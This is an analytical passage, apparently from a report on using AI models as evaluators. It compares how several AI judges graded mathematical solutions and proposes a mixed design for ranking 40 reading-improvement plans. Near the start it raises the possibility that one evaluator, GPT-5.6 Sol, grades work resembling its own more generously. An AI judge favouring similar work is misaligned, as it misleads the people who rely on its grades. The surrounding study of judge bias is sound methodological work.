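| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

All four evaluators ranked Astra first but disagreed about the order of the others. They all accepted the same eight of Astra's solutions and split over seven more, so at least one evaluator must be wrong about each of those seven. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted all seven, Kimi K3 accepted five, and the other two accepted one each.

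Of all the evaluators, GPT-5.6 Sol graded the two OpenAI solvers most generously and the other five solvers most strictly. A statistical model that assigns each evaluator a single level of severity can't describe this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol may give higher grades to work that resembles its own, or it may be better at mathematics and so able to follow difficult proofs and find gaps the others miss. The counts fit both explanations, so someone has to check the proofs to distinguish them.

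The evaluators differed much more on whether a submission claimed more than it had established. Kimi K3 found overclaiming in 13 of GLM-5.3's 82 submissions, while GLM-5.3 found it in 59 of the same 82, so they must have disagreed on at least 46. If overclaiming has one correct definition, one of them was wrong in each disagreement, and their average error rate was at least 28%. But they probably also differed in how strictly they defined overclaiming.

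Ten problems have a solution that all four evaluators accepted, and eighteen have one that at least one evaluator accepted. Unanimous acceptance doesn't prove a solution correct, because leading models share many errors. In one submission, Kimi K3 tested a program against a second, brute-force program, but the test missed a mistake because both programs used the same incorrect convention. Checking against an independent identity exposed it.

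Li and colleagues say that false positive and false negative rates can't be estimated from agreement alone. They propose that experts check a sample of unanimous acceptances, disputed cases and unanimous rejections without seeing the AI verdicts. If experts checked ten unanimously accepted solutions and found them all correct, the error rate for such solutions could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The tasks also have solutions that are either correct or incorrect, whereas experts comparing two sound research plans would have no decisive step to check.

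### An evaluation of 40 research plans

Suppose a foundation has 40 plans for improving reading in primary schools. It could combine four kinds of evidence.

| Part | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three AI judges compare 200 pairs of plans, each in both orders | Reversals, random error and differences between the judges | A mistake that all three make |
| The same judges compare 60 pairs of known order, mixed in with the rest | A shared failure to notice a real difference | Mistakes about qualities that the pairs don't vary |
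| Six experts rank 12 of the 40 plans without seeing the tournament | A preference that the AI judges share and the experts don't | A mistake that experts and AI judges share |
| Teams carry out six of the plans | Plans that look good but work badly | Small differences, and anything that the outcome doesn't measure |

The 60 known pairs would be error-free trial designs like those in the tutoring experiment, but for reading programmes. They would look like the other pairs but wouldn't count towards the ranking of the 40 plans. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set like this to measure judges' accuracy and shared errors. With 60 pairs, the foundation could detect an error correlation of 0.56 between two judges but might miss one of 0.2. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that such a labelled set is usually better used to adjust the weight of the whole panel's votes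 than to remove its least accurate members.

The experts would receive four plans drawn at random from each third of the tournament ranking. A lottery would pick two plans from each third for the teams to carry out, so that some plans the AI judges ranked low are tested too.

### What a conflict between the parts means

Suppose the AI judges reverse their verdicts on 12% of the known pairs when the order is swapped, so at least 6% of their verdicts on those pairs are wrong. Suppose also that their majority verdict, with both orders combined, picks the better design on only 45 of the 60 pairs, an error rate of 25%. Most of the errors are then consistent, so swapping the order can't reveal them and more comparisons by the same judges can't correct them.

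If the judges do well on the known pairs but the experts rank the 12 plans differently, the cause is less clear. The AI judges may recognise a precise trial but misjudge the importance of its question. The experts may share a prejudice against an unfamiliar method, or the two groups may weigh the criteria differently. The foundation should first check that the conflict is real, because two unrelated rankings of 12 plans can easily have a Kendall correlation between −0.4 and 0.4. It could then ask both groups to judge the disputed plans on one criterion at a time. If they agree on rigour and importance but not overall, they disagree about the weights, and the foundation has to decide which weights suit its purpose.

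A conflict with the results of the six studies matters most, but six is a small sample. Even if the ranking were worthless, both plans from the top third would beat both from the bottom third one time in six. If a highly ranked plan fails, the team may have carried it out badly, so a second team should repeat it before the foundation blames the judges. If it fails again, the experts and the AI judges probably shared a mistake, perhaps assuming that the method would work, as reviewers did with the AI-generated ideas that Si and colleagues tested.

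The foundation shouldn't average the four parts into one score, because that would hide these conflicts. If all four parts agree, the foundation has good reason to believe that the top third of the plans is better than the bottom third on the outcome it measured. It can't say that the first plan is better than the second, because that would take many more verdicts and more than six studies.

### Headroom above the 40 plans

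None of the four parts compares the 40 plans with any plan outside the pool, so the foundation can't claim that its winner is close to the best possible plan, that the winner would achieve 80% of the possible benefit, or that further work on it would be wasted.

If someone writes a new plan and a repeated study shows that it raises reading scores by two points more than the winner, the best possible plan must beat the winner by at least two points. The foundation could also commission 20 plans from a team that had seen none of the 40. If none of the 20 beats the winner, the foundation can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the plans that team might write would beat it. This limits the chance of getting a better plan from the same team, but it doesn't limit how much better a plan from another source might be. It also depends on having judges who can recognise a better plan.

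An evaluator may be able to prove that a piece of work cannot be improved on a single criterion. With the number of pupils and the school records fixed, a statistician might show that no trial design in a defined class can estimate a programme's effect more precisely than the winning plan does. Even with that proof, a different programme might teach children to read much better.
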